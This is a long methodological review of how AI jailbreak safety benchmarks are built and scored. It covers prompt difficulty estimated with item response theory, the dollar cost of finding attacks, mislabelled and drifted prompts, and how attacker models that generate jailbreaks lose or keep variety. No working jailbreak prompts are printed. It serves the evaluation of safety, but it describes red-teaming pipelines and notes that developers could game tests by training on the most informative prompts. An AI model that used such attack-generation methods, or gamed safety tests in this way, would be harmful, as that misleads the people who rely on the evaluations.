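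Responses to MultiJail depended mainly on one dimension. The strongest factor was 7.37 times as large as the next, above the researchers' minimum of 3. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

They also tested whether the model could predict responses it hadn't seen. They measured the chance that it would give a randomly chosen safe response a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5.

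| What the researchers held back | IRT model | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the responses | 0.939 | 0.894 |
| A whole family of models | 0.834 | 0.863 |

The IRT model also scored 0.875 on a language left out of its fitting data, while methods based on each language's past failure rates did no better than guessing. But for a new family of models, IRT did worse than looking up how often other models had failed on the same prompt in the same language. Most benchmark makers face this second case, because they want to know how a new model will respond to old prompts.

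The same structure would suit generated jailbreak prompts, with the attack technique in place of the language. Then b would be the difficulty of the seed request, γ the effect of the technique on all requests, and τ the effect of combining the two. This would help with benchmarks like Strata-Sword, where each method belongs to only one level, and DiagSafe, which grades prompts by the number of techniques. The benchmark's maker would need to apply several techniques to the same seed requests, as Hossain and colleagues did, and test at least a sample of the combinations on many models.

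### What low or negative discrimination reveals

When a prompt's discrimination is near zero, safe and unsafe models are almost equally likely to respond to it safely. The prompt's wording may be unclear, or the judge's verdicts on the responses may be close to random. Either way, the prompt adds noise to the score.

Negative discrimination is more serious because it means safer models are more likely to fail the prompt. With a = −2 and b = 0, a model with θ = 1 has a 12% chance of responding safely, compared with 88% for a model with θ = −1.

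Truong and colleagues found a prompt in AIR-Bench 2024 that used Australian slang to ask for an unflattering portrait of a businesswoman, whom it called a "bird". Models that took the word literally wrote stories about birds and scored better than models that understood the request. A low overall failure rate wouldn't have revealed this problem. Weaker models could also score better on complicated jailbreak prompts because they misunderstand them.

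The researchers used such reversed patterns to look for faulty items in nine benchmarks. For each benchmark, experts read the 50 items whose results correlated most poorly with those of the other items. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of these items had real flaws. The method can't find every bad item, because a flawed prompt can still put the models in the right order.

A sound prompt can also have negative discrimination if it measures something else. In a benchmark of mostly harmful requests, a harmless request would probably have negative discrimination, since the strictest models refuse it most often. Truong and colleagues show mathematically that negative correlations between items can arise when a test has several dimensions. Benchmark makers should therefore read a flagged prompt before deleting it, and move it to another scale if it is sound.

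Spagliardi and colleagues used a standard setting that allows only positive discrimination, so a reversed prompt would probably appear to have low discrimination. A simple extra check is to correlate the models' responses to each prompt with their scores on all the others. This doesn't require fitting an IRT model, and *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists it among several standard ways to detect bad items.

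### How many models does it take?

Human exams often have thousands of test takers, while an AI benchmark has far more items than models. This makes discrimination especially hard to estimate. If a prompt happens to divide a small group of models perfectly, its estimated discrimination grows without limit.

Part of what makes a prompt look excellent in one group of models is luck, even with well over a hundred models in all. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this by splitting their models into two halves. They picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half and checked them in the other. These prompts kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination on HarmBench and 28% on AdvBench. The figures rose to 76% and 68% after the researchers added assumptions that pull extreme values towards the average.

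*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from simulations, where the true values are known. It compared four estimation methods under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. The classical methods can become too slow for large benchmarks, but the faster ones can give unreliable rankings and item values when there are few models or when the models' abilities don't follow a bell curve. Safety data often covers few models, and their abilities often don't follow a bell curve because many cluster near the top.

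Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations to find flawed items. Response data for jailbreak prompts covers far fewer models. The public data for the benchmark by Chao and colleagues covers 2,001 items but only ten models. Strata-Sword tested 23 models and DiagSafe tested 11.

With 23 models, even the simple failure rate on one prompt is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction when the true rate is 50%. A group this size can show whether one level is harder on average than another, but it can't reliably grade individual prompts. Adding several settings of the same model helps little because their abilities are similar. In the study by Zhang, Patel and colleagues, two settings of one model differed in ability by 0.044 on average, while different models with similar failure rates differed by 0.465.

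### Why the values change as new models arrive

Spagliardi and colleagues warn that difficulty and discrimination depend on which models are tested and aren't fixed properties of the prompts. This matters for a graded benchmark because its maker publishes the levels once and people may use them for years.

A uniform improvement in the models' safety is easy to correct for. Suppose every new model is one unit safer than its predecessor. If the maker estimates the difficulties again from the new models alone and sets their average ability to zero, every prompt will appear one unit easier, but the order and spacing of the prompts will stay the same. The maker can measure this shift by testing some of the old models along with the new ones, and then remove it.

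The other kind is a real change in the prompts' order of difficulty. Developers may train new models to refuse one published technique but not another. Prompts that use the first technique might then become two units easier, while the others become only half a unit easier. Subtracting a constant can't correct this, because a prompt from the hardest level may now belong in the easiest. Anchor prompts would help detect the change, but the benchmark's maker would have to choose ones that developers hadn't trained against, and companies rarely publish which prompts they train against.

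Truong and colleagues advise adding new models to the reference group every quarter. A group can become outdated quickly. Ai2's analysis appeared in September 2026, but all its models date from March 2025 or earlier. A published difficulty should therefore come with its date and a list of the models used to estimate it.

Publishing estimates of how informative each prompt is also carries a risk. Ai2 points out that someone could use these estimates to remove the best safety questions and produce a weaker test that an unsafe model would pass. A developer could also train on just the most informative prompts, which gets easier as the test gets shorter.

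### Cost as a measure of difficulty

Another way to measure difficulty is by the effort an attacker needs. *SoK* defines "attack overhead" as the time and the tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) used over all rounds of an attack. The token count includes both the attacker model's tokens and the target's.

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 measures difficulty by how much money it takes to find an attack that works. The attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain cost $58 to find, while one for the cyber domain alone cost $24. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the second model that failed. The search failed for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI could give only a lower bound on the cost for those models.

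The cost of a successful attack is a useful measure when attack success rates no longer distinguish the models. Two models that withstand every prompt on a fixed list both score 0%, although a slightly longer search might find a prompt that works on one of them. The cost is also meaningful outside the test because it can be compared with what a criminal group could afford.

A simplified calculation shows how such a figure arises and why a failed search gives only a lower bound. Suppose testing one candidate attack costs c dollars and a share p of all candidates work. On average, finding one that works costs

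c / p.

If each candidate costs $2 and one in 100 works, the average cost per success is $200. If a tester tries n candidates at a cost of c each and none works, the tester can be 95% confident that p, the chance that a candidate works, is below 3/n. The average cost per success is then probably above n × c / 3, a third of what the tester has spent, so showing that a model costs at least a given amount to break takes about three times that amount.

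The dollar figures depend on the attacker. FAR.AI's estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that experts found about ten times as many working attacks on some models. Costs can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety, such as cheaper computing or better public tools. Comparing two models at the same time with the same toolkit avoids most of these problems. To compare a figure from 2026 with one from 2028, the tester would need to run the old toolkit again and count tokens as well as money.

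Cost in this sense measures the strength of a model's safeguards, which corresponds to θ, and doesn't measure a prompt's difficulty. A prompt that took thousands of dollars to find against one model may fail on every other model, or jailbreak most of them on the first attempt. The benchmark's maker still has to run the prompt on other models to learn how difficult it is for them.

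## What goes wrong with the quality of the prompts?

If every model in a test answers a prompt, item response theory rates the prompt as extremely hard to withstand, even if it is harmless and the models were right to answer it. Someone has to read the prompts to tell harmless ones from strong attacks, because the responses alone don't show the difference. Researchers who did so found harmless seed requests, rewrites that had lost their harmful aim, questions without a usable answer, and wrong category labels.

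### Seed requests that aren't harmful

A test has content validity if its items represent what it is supposed to measure. In a jailbreak benchmark, complying with a seed request should break the policy the benchmark is based on. Chouldechova and colleagues checked whether this was true of 160 seed requests that Chu and colleagues had written for a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. The set has ten requests for each of 16 kinds of use that major AI providers forbid.

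The results on the plain requests suggested a problem with the prompts. Without any jailbreak, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the comparison, to 52% for Vicuna 7B. In some categories it reached 80–94%. One of these was adult content, which included requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge their subscribers. The providers' policies do not, on any reasonable reading, forbid answering these requests.

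Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Many of the requests asked only whether the model could do something forbidden, and left out the details it would need to do it. Llama 3 treated one request for campaign materials as a marketing request and asked for more information. It refused the one request that was clearly a violation.

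Chu and colleagues reported that political activities had the highest ASR of any category, at over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. If this reading of the requests is right, that figure is weak evidence of how safe the models are. The reading covers only ten requests, and the policy is vague enough for people to disagree about the seven borderline ones. But even if all seven count as harmful, a fifth of the requests in the category don't belong in it.

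*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 18,000 questions and responses from six common collections, including HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AdvBench, and found four recurring defects in the questions. Models don't refuse some of them, and others are too vague. Some already include a scenario, which mixes the jailbreak with the seed request. Others only look malicious. For example, deleting the word "illegally" from a question about how to remove fingerprints leaves an ordinary cleaning question with the same answer.

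Huang and colleagues wanted a small set, so they kept 200 of 1,823 questions and rewrote most of those. The other 1,623 weren't necessarily faulty. Their main rule was that the target models must refuse each question when asked plainly, which prevents high scores without a jailbreak. However, models also refuse harmless requests, so a refusal doesn't prove that a question is harmful. The rule also makes the choice of questions depend on the models used. Huang and colleagues had to put 20 questions, on subjects such as legal and financial advice, into a separate set because the companies' models treat these questions differently.

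Seed requests can also be too obviously harmful. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench often contain alarming wording that real attackers rarely use. A model that reacts mainly to such wording will look safer on these requests than it is.

### Rewrites that lose the harmful aim

An attacker model may disguise a request so thoroughly that nothing harmful is left. *HarmTransform* (2025) describes rewrites that human annotators could not tell from harmless text, and recommends leaving them out of benchmarks.

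This drift can lower or raise the ASR, depending on what the judge checks. A judge that compares the response with the seed request should record a failed attack, because the response doesn't serve the original aim. A judge that is given only the rewritten prompt, or that checks only for a refusal, will probably record a success.

The similarity score that Hossain and colleagues used in their filter relies on an embedding model. This model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the score measures how close two lists are. But two texts can score high because they share a topic, even if their aims differ, as with a question about committing fraud and one about detecting it. And a faithful rewrite that places the request inside a long story may score low because most of the text is about something else.

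The combined score, OPTIMUS, doesn't solve this. It is highest when the similarity is about 0.57 and the estimated probability that the prompt is harmful is about 0.43. A harmless question on the same topic could easily have both values.

*Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) used a matching test instead. GPT-4o read a rewritten prompt and picked the seed request it came from out of a list of 22. It was right 86.59% of the time, compared with 4.5% for random guessing. That figure matches 381 correct answers out of 440, the number of ways to combine the test's 20 templates with the 22 requests. But each request represents a different category of harm, so GPT-4o could often pick the right one from the topic alone. The test would be harder if the list also included a harmless request on the same topic, like those JailbreakBench pairs with its harmful ones.

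The most direct method is to ask a model whether a rewritten prompt keeps the original's harmful aim. *HarmTransform* does this with a yes/no question and reports the share of rewrites that get a yes. *DARWIN* (2026) instructs the model not to treat a shared topic or shared keywords as evidence of the same aim, and not to count prevention or general discussion. These rules target the cases that a similarity score gets wrong.

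Li and colleagues used a model to check DiagSafe's instruction tasks, and it rejected 746 of 1,737 readable candidates (43%) in the first round. One rejected rewrite asked only for a headline about a harmful subject, which a model could write without giving any harmful information. The checker also looked for contradictions and implausible scenarios, so drift was not the only reason for rejection.

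A checker of this kind also makes mistakes. If it caught nine out of ten bad rewrites and never rejected a good one, the 746 rejections would imply about 829 bad rewrites, of which 83 got through. Those 83 would be about 8% of the 991 that passed the first round.

A benchmark maker can also guard against drift when scoring the responses. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the response is relevant to the original harmful aim, factually correct, in a workable order where order matters, and complete enough to be useful. A prompt that has drifted from that aim is very unlikely to succeed under this rule. However, if a model tries to help with a serious crime but gets the facts wrong, the attack counts as a failure. The paper therefore presents the rule as an addition to refusal tests.

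Looser scoring rules count many responses as successful attacks even though the model misunderstood the question. Huang and colleagues collected responses of this kind. A search for refusal phrases counted 73% of them as successful attacks, HarmBench's judge 22%, and the team's own checklist for each question 7%.

### Questions without answers

A prompt can keep its harmful aim and still be a poor test because it has no definite answer. Huang and colleagues give the example of a question about using malware to extract sensitive information that doesn't specify the malware or the information. A model can only reply in general terms, so the verdict depends on whether the judge counts a general answer as help.

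*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before they respond, avoids this by starting from the answer. It first identified Wikipedia articles likely to contain harmful information, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write questions that those articles could answer. Each question comes with a summary of the unsafe answer for a judge to compare with the response.

This method limits what a benchmark can cover. The makers left out privacy, intellectual property and specialised advice because Wikipedia was unsuitable for them. The full set has 987 questions in 20 subcategories, but some subcategories had fewer than 20 usable questions, so the balanced version has only 346. The answers are also public, so the questions are a weak test of whether a model would reveal something that is hard to find.

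### Wrong labels

Safety datasets label each prompt as harmful or safe. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for safety classifiers. They agreed with the original label for 72.5% of the prompts. Another 15.2% had been labeled safe but were judged harmful, and the remaining 12.3% had been labeled harmful but were judged safe.

The 12.3% of prompts that changed from harmful to safe matter most for a jailbreak benchmark, because they would be included by mistake. The three figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the prompts. If half the prompts were labelled harmful, about a quarter of those labels would be wrong by the annotators' standard. Adversarial prompts, which are disguised, were harder to label. Of these, 18.7% changed from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the other prompts.

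*CourtGuard* (2026) reports corrections to 14.67% of the labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% of those in ToxicChat, two other safety datasets. Three human auditors had to agree on each change. They checked only items that a model had flagged as violations, so the audit could find harmful items marked safe but not harmless items marked harmful, and the full error rate may be higher.

Category labels seem less reliable than the basic label of harmful or safe. *ATBench* (2026) is a machine-generated benchmark of agent trajectories, which are records of what an AI system did with its tools. Five of its makers checked every item before release. They changed only five verdicts between safe and unsafe, but made 165 corrections, across 129 items, to the labels for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the resulting harm.

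Some of these disagreements come from the categories themselves. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) relabelled prompts for image generators under a common scheme and found widespread disagreement with the original labels. It moved many prompts from criminal activity to economic harm, and some prompts belonged in several categories. In the catch-all category of other harms, however, a check of 66 prompts found that only 49% of the new labels were correct.

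Rewriting a request can make a correct label wrong. Hossain and colleagues had six models vote on the category of each seed request, then gave that category to every prompt made from it. If a rewrite moves closer to another kind of attack, it still keeps the seed's label.

Putting a prompt in the wrong category doesn't change a model's overall ASR, but it does change the ASR for each category, which developers use to decide what to fix. If four of the 40 prompts in a category belong elsewhere, they can move that category's ASR by up to ten percentage points.

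### What DiagSafe's human review can show

Li and colleagues had experts review a sample of DiagSafe's prompts, four for each of the 84 labels, and the experts accepted 324 of the 336 (96.4%). The 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method, is 93.9% to 97.9%. If the sample represents the whole benchmark, between about 70 and 215 of its 3,489 prompts are unsuitable. This estimate is approximate because the sample includes the same number of prompts from small labels as from large ones.

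This is a good result for machine-written prompts, but the standard was lenient. The experts sorted prompts into harmful, potentially harmful and benign, and accepted the first two groups. A prompt counted as potentially harmful if a model could partly answer it safely but a direct answer might break the rules. By that standard, eight of the ten political requests that Chouldechova and colleagues examined might have passed.

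The sample also says very little about any single label. If a share x of a label's prompts is bad, the chance that all four sampled prompts are good is

(1 − x)⁴.

| Bad prompts in the label | Chance that the review finds none |
|---|---|
| 10% | 66% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |

Even if all four of the prompts checked for a label pass, up to 53% of that label's prompts could be bad, at the 95% confidence level. A single rejection also doesn't show that a label is worse than the rest. If 3.6% of the prompts in every label were bad, about 11 of the 84 labels would have at least one rejection by chance. The 12 rejected prompts could come from 12 different labels, or from three labels in which all four checked prompts failed.

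The experts would need to read 14 prompts per label to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad prompt in a label where a fifth are bad. That is 1,176 prompts, or a third of the benchmark. It would be less work to keep the random sample for the overall estimate and add a second sample of suspicious prompts, such as those that every model answered.

### How bad prompts change the scores

Suppose that 30 of a benchmark's 200 prompts (15%) are harmless, that every model answers them, and that the judge counts each answer as a success. If s is a model's success rate on the 170 harmful prompts, its reported rate is

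ASR = 0.15 + 0.85 × s.

| Model | ASR on the harmful prompts | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 15% |
| B | 10% | 23.5% |
| C | 20% | 32% |
| D | 40% | 49% |

Model A never gives a harmful answer but appears to fail on about one prompt in seven. Model D fails four times as often as model B, but its reported ASR is only about twice as high. The reported gap between any two models is 15% smaller than the true gap.

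The smaller gaps also make the models harder to tell apart. If all 200 prompts were harmful, the 95% confidence intervals for B and C would be about 5.8–14.2% and 14.5–25.5%, which do not quite overlap. With 30 harmless prompts among the 200, the intervals are about 17.6–29.4% and 25.5–38.5%. These overlap, so the benchmark no longer clearly separates the two models and its separability falls.

If the harmless prompts came from harmless seed requests, subtracting each model's ASR on the plain requests would remove the extra 15 points. The MLCommons results allow this subtraction, but the measured effect of the jailbreaks would still be 15% too small.

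If the 30 prompts lost their harmful aim in rewriting and the judge compares responses with the seed request, they count as failed attacks for every model. The reported rates for B, C and D are then 8.5%, 17% and 34%, which are too low instead of too high, but the gaps between models shrink just as much.

In both cases the models stay in the right order, because the bad prompts affect them all equally. The order can change if one model is more cautious than the others. Suppose model C refuses 20 of the 30 harmless prompts. Attacks on C then count as successful for 34 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones, so its reported ASR is 22%. C therefore looks safer than model B, although it gives harmful answers twice as often.

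Keeping only the prompts that succeed raises the share of harmless prompts in a benchmark, just as it raises the share of the judge's mistakes. Suppose 75 prompts in a pool of 2,500, or 3%, are harmless. If the maker keeps the 500 prompts that succeeded against the most development models, all 75 will probably be kept, because every model answers harmless prompts. They would then make up 15% of the benchmark. Reviewers who checked the original pool would have found that 97% of the prompts were good, so they should draw their sample after the selection.

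## How varied are the generated prompts?

A benchmark can test very little, even if every prompt is valid, when the prompts are nearly the same. Language models repeat themselves when asked for many texts of one kind, and selecting prompts that succeed as jailbreaks makes this worse. Repetition leaves weaknesses untested and makes a large benchmark less precise than its size suggests.

### Why language models repeat themselves

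A language model chooses each word at random, with more probable words chosen more often. When a few continuations have most of the probability, a thousand requests for a jailbreak prompt mostly return variations on a few ideas.

The training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant makes its output more uniform. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traced this effect through the published training stages of Olmo 3, an open model family, using 13 models and 15 tasks. How much variety was lost depended on the training data as well as the method. The loss came from the models' parameters, not from having them reason step by step before answering.

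One likely cause is typicality bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that people who rate responses during training tend to prefer familiar text, so the model learns to produce it. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) suggests that training on text written by models and too little variety in the training data may also contribute. This research concerns ordinary writing, but many attacker models are chat models that went through the same kind of training.

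### How success narrows the prompts

Suppose an attacker model uses tactic A for a share p of its prompts and tactic B for the rest. A works 60% of the time and B works 50% of the time, so the expected success rate is

0.6p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.1p.

This is highest when p = 1. A model trained only to succeed will therefore tend to stop using B, even though B works nearly as well and may reveal a different weakness.

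Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this counteracts the narrowing but doesn't remove its cause, which is maximising expected reward. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the output that earned it. The model then uses each tactic in proportion to its reward, or about 55% A and 45% B in this example.

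*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured how much an attacker model's prompts became less varied in three training runs. The attacker earned a reward only when an attack succeeded, while the target model trained on the successful attacks. At intervals, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 seed requests, and Tava used an embedding model to measure the average distance between prompts for the same request. This distance fell by 37–39% over 12 rounds. The share of seed requests for which the first prompt jailbroke the original target rose from 0–4% to 58–85%.

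One family of tactics grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% late in training. Its final share was 79% in one run but 32% in another. In two runs, the variety of the prompts rose by as much as 66% before falling, so a developer who checked only the first few updates would have missed the decline.

Tava didn't test a different reward, so its experiment can't show how much of the loss came from rewarding only success. The prompts also grew longer, and longer texts tend to lie closer together in an embedding. Comparing prompts of similar length reduced the measured loss to 28–32%.

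*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) found that training an attacker against a single target often narrowed the range of its attacks, while training it against several different targets kept them more varied.

A benchmark can also become less varied, even if the attacker isn't trained. Zhang and colleagues kept only the most successful prompts, which removed almost a quarter of the seed requests.

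### How to measure variety

The simplest measures of variety count shared word sequences. One of them, Self-BLEU, scores from 0 to 1 how closely the short word sequences in each prompt match those in the other prompts. A high score means that the set is repetitive. But a paraphrase shares few word sequences with the original, so a set of paraphrases gets a low score even though its prompts mean the same thing.

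Embeddings recognise many paraphrases. If u and v are the lists of numbers that represent two prompts, their cosine distance is

d = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. Researchers usually report the average distance over all pairs of prompts.

This distance depends on both a prompt's topic and its tactic. Two prompts that use the same trick to ask about fraud and about weapons can be far apart, even though they test the same weakness. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that prompts with varied embeddings don't necessarily vary in attack style or risk category.

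Comparing the text of prompts may also miss variation in their images. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of attacks on models that process images, has nearly 30,000 prompts for 7,826 seed requests and includes a check for redundant text. The check excludes one attack method whose prompts share a text template and carry the harmful content in the image, so their texts would have been almost 100% similar whatever the images contained.

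Some researchers count near-duplicates, which are prompts whose similarity exceeds a chosen cut-off. Using a cut-off of 0.95, Tava found that near-duplicates made up only 13–21% of the prompts at the end of training, although the average distance had fallen by more than a third. Such a count can miss paraphrases of one template, because their similarity can easily stay below the cut-off.

A benchmark's maker can also label each prompt with its tactic or its category of harm and count the labels. A simple count ignores how evenly the prompts are spread, so some researchers use normalised entropy. With K categories and a share p of the prompts in each,

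D = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K) / ln K.

D is 1 when all categories have equal shares and 0 when every prompt is in the same category. Both the count and the entropy depend on the list of labels and on whoever assigns them.

These measures can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) compared its own method with PAIR and with AutoDAN, an attack that evolves human-written jailbreak prompts. These are the results for successful prompts against Vicuna-7B:

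| Method | Average similarity | Distinct tactics |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.53 | 27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.97 | 36 |
| WildTeaming | 0.53 | 55 |

PAIR's prompts are far more varied than AutoDAN's when measured by average similarity, but AutoDAN's contain more tactics. This may be because AutoDAN reuses long texts that each combine many tactics. PAIR's and WildTeaming's prompts look equally varied by the same measure, but WildTeaming's contain twice as many tactics.

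The choice of measure also affects whether a loss of variety is detected. *RedTopic* (2025) found that, in existing attack methods, topic variety fell as success rose, while variety of words or sentences had little relation to success.

None of these measures uses the target models' responses. If two prompts repeatedly succeed on the same models and fail on the rest, they may well test the same weakness, even if their wording is very different. Checking this requires results from many models.

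### Keeping the prompts varied

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes Verbalized Sampling, a way to get more varied output without training. The user asks a model for several answers with a probability for each, then draws one from that list. The other methods change how the attacker searches or what it learns from.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used an archive with one place for each combination of ten categories of harm and ten styles of attack. Each round has four steps:

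1. The program picks a prompt from the archive and chooses a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
2. The attacker model rewrites the prompt to fit the chosen cell.
3. A filter discards the new prompt if it shares too many word sequences with the old one.
4. The target model responds, and a judge compares the response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The prompt with the more harmful response keeps the place.

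A prompt competes only with others in its cell, which should keep one trick from filling the archive. But the categories overlap, so nearly the same prompt can win in many cells. When the researchers removed the filter in step 3, the attack success rate (ASR), counted over the prompts in the archive, rose from 92% to 99%, and self-BLEU, which is higher when prompts are more alike, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

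The grid also limits variety to categories chosen in advance. It includes only ten styles of attack, and the program doesn't check whether each rewritten prompt fits its cell.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an attacker model for novelty as well as success. A language model first produced many different harmful goals. The attacker then made a series of attempts at each goal, and its reward was higher when an attempt succeeded and when it differed more from the most similar earlier attempt. In one version, the researchers removed the part of the embedding that represents the goal before comparing attempts, so the attacker had to vary its style. They also penalised long prompts, because the attacker could seem more varied just by adding irrelevant text.

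The table shows the share of successful attacks and two diversity scores based on embeddings, where higher means more varied.

| Attacker | Success | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Earlier novelty method | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| New method | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| New method, rewarded for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

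Beutel and colleagues found that training attackers for success alone almost eliminated variety, while their new method restored much of it but moderately reduced success. The scores should be read with some caution, because they also found that the earlier novelty method's attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their seemingly high diversity. Their own attackers also tended to ignore the assigned goals. When a judge checked whether the response met the specific goal, both versions of the new method succeeded only 3% of the time.

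Later attempts to reward variety have had mixed results. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that such a reward made attacks more varied and more successful on unfamiliar tasks in one case, but training collapsed under some other settings. In *Active Attacks* (2025), attackers built with earlier variety-seeking methods still converged on a single category of harm. The paper's own method found attacks in six of 11 categories.

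WildTeaming drew on the variety of real users' jailbreaks. It used GPT-4 to list the tactics in 16,854 jailbreak prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, then grouped the resulting 105,438 mentions of tactics into 5,688 clusters. An attacker model then combined a seed request with a random selection of tactics to write a new prompt. Two filters removed prompts that had strayed from the topic or were no longer risky enough.

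WildTeaming was good at finding several different attacks for the same request. The researchers measured how often each method found one, two, three, four and five distinct attacks on Vicuna-7B within 30 attempts, counting attacks as distinct if their similarity was below 0.75. The average of the five rates was 88% for WildTeaming and 60% for PAIR.

The 5,688 clusters probably overstate the number of different tactics. Counted separately, the two collections had 2,526 and 3,903 clusters, which implies that only about 740 appeared in both. Many clusters could be rare tactics or different descriptions of the same tactic. The collection still influences later benchmarks. Hossain and colleagues extracted their 912 strategies from WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that the WildTeaming researchers generated, so any gaps in it may carry over to those strategies.

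### How MultiBreak was built and how varied it is

In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of conversations with two to six user turns. They collected material from 14 existing datasets and removed near-duplicates and harmless items, leaving 3,010 seed requests. Three attacker models wrote conversations for these requests, and the researchers tested the conversations on four development models using automatic judges.

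The researchers kept a conversation if at least 75% of the verdicts were successes and the conversation was close enough in meaning to the seed request. If the verdicts were split, another model rewrote the conversation for a second try. The researchers then retrained the attackers on the accepted conversations and removed the seed requests that had succeeded, so the next round focused on the remaining requests.

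The finished benchmark has 10,389 conversations for 2,665 seed requests. Removing successful requests spreads the conversations over more requests but doesn't stop the attackers from repeating tactics, because they learn from attacks that have already worked.

Song and colleagues report a diversity score of 0.942, compared with 0.680 to 0.843 for four earlier benchmarks. This score is the normalised entropy over 26 categories of harm, so it doesn't measure variety in tactics or wording. A benchmark that applied one template to an equal number of requests in each category would score 1.

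The score also changes little when the mix of categories changes a lot. High-risk advice, such as medical or financial advice, made up 8% of the original material and 25% of the finished conversations, while fraud fell from 20% to 9%. Applying the same formula to the nine broad categories gives 0.95 for the original material and 0.91 for the finished conversations.

Song and colleagues attribute these shifts to differences in how strongly models resist each category. Keeping the prompts that succeeded therefore changed the benchmark's content, and the content affects the overall ASR. Across the tested models, the ASR ranged from about 60% in the lowest categories to at least 79% in the highest.

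### How many independent prompts is a benchmark worth?

Prompts made from the same seed request tend to succeed or fail together, because models refuse some requests more readily than others. The fiftieth prompt for one request therefore adds less information than the first prompt for a new one. Statisticians describe this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of prompts per seed request, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same request. ρ is 0 when the prompts are independent and 1 when every prompt for a request has the same outcome, in which case one prompt per request would be enough. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative.

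Hossain and colleagues made 912 prompts from each of 125 seed requests. They don't report ρ, but even a small value has a large effect. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is

1 + 911 × 0.05 = 46.55,

so the 114,000 prompts carry as much information as about 2,450 independent ones. At an ASR of 50%, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 2 percentage points in each direction, instead of the 0.3 points that the full count suggests.

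Most of that information would already be there with far fewer prompts:

| Prompts per seed request | Total prompts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 125 |
| 10 | 1,250 | 862 |
| 100 | 12,500 | 2,101 |
| 912 | 114,000 | 2,449 |

The effective sample size can't exceed 125 / 0.05, or 2,500, however many prompts the maker adds. Spreading the same 114,000 prompts over 1,000 seed requests would raise the effective sample size to about 17,000. MultiBreak has less than a tenth as many prompts as the grid, but only about four per seed request. With the same ρ, its effective sample size would be about 9,070, nearly four times the grid's.

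These figures depend heavily on the assumed correlation. For the grid, the effective sample size would be about 11,300 if ρ were 0.01 and about 620 if ρ were 0.2. Prompts that share a strategy may also succeed or fail together. If their correlation is also 0.05, the 124 other prompts with the same strategy add 6.2 to the design effect, and the effective sample size falls from 2,449 to about 2,160.

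A tester who has the results doesn't need to guess ρ. Clustered standard errors take the similarity directly from the data by treating each seed request, with all its prompts, as one unit. For each request k, the tester calculates S, the number of successes minus the number expected at the overall ASR. With K requests and N prompts in total,

standard error = √(S₁² + S₂² + … + S_K²) / N.

Suppose four seed requests have five prompts each, with 5, 4, 1 and 0 successes. The ASR is 10/20, or 50%, so the expected number of successes for each request is 2.5. The actual numbers differ from this by 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5. The squares of these differences add up to 17, so the standard error is √17 / 20, or 20.6 percentage points. The usual formula, which treats the 20 verdicts as independent, gives only 11.2 points. Four requests are too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation is the same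 for 125.

Resampling can serve the same purpose if the tester draws seed requests at random, each with all its prompts, instead of drawing single prompts. Tava calculated confidence intervals this way, using 2,000 draws and eight prompts per seed request.

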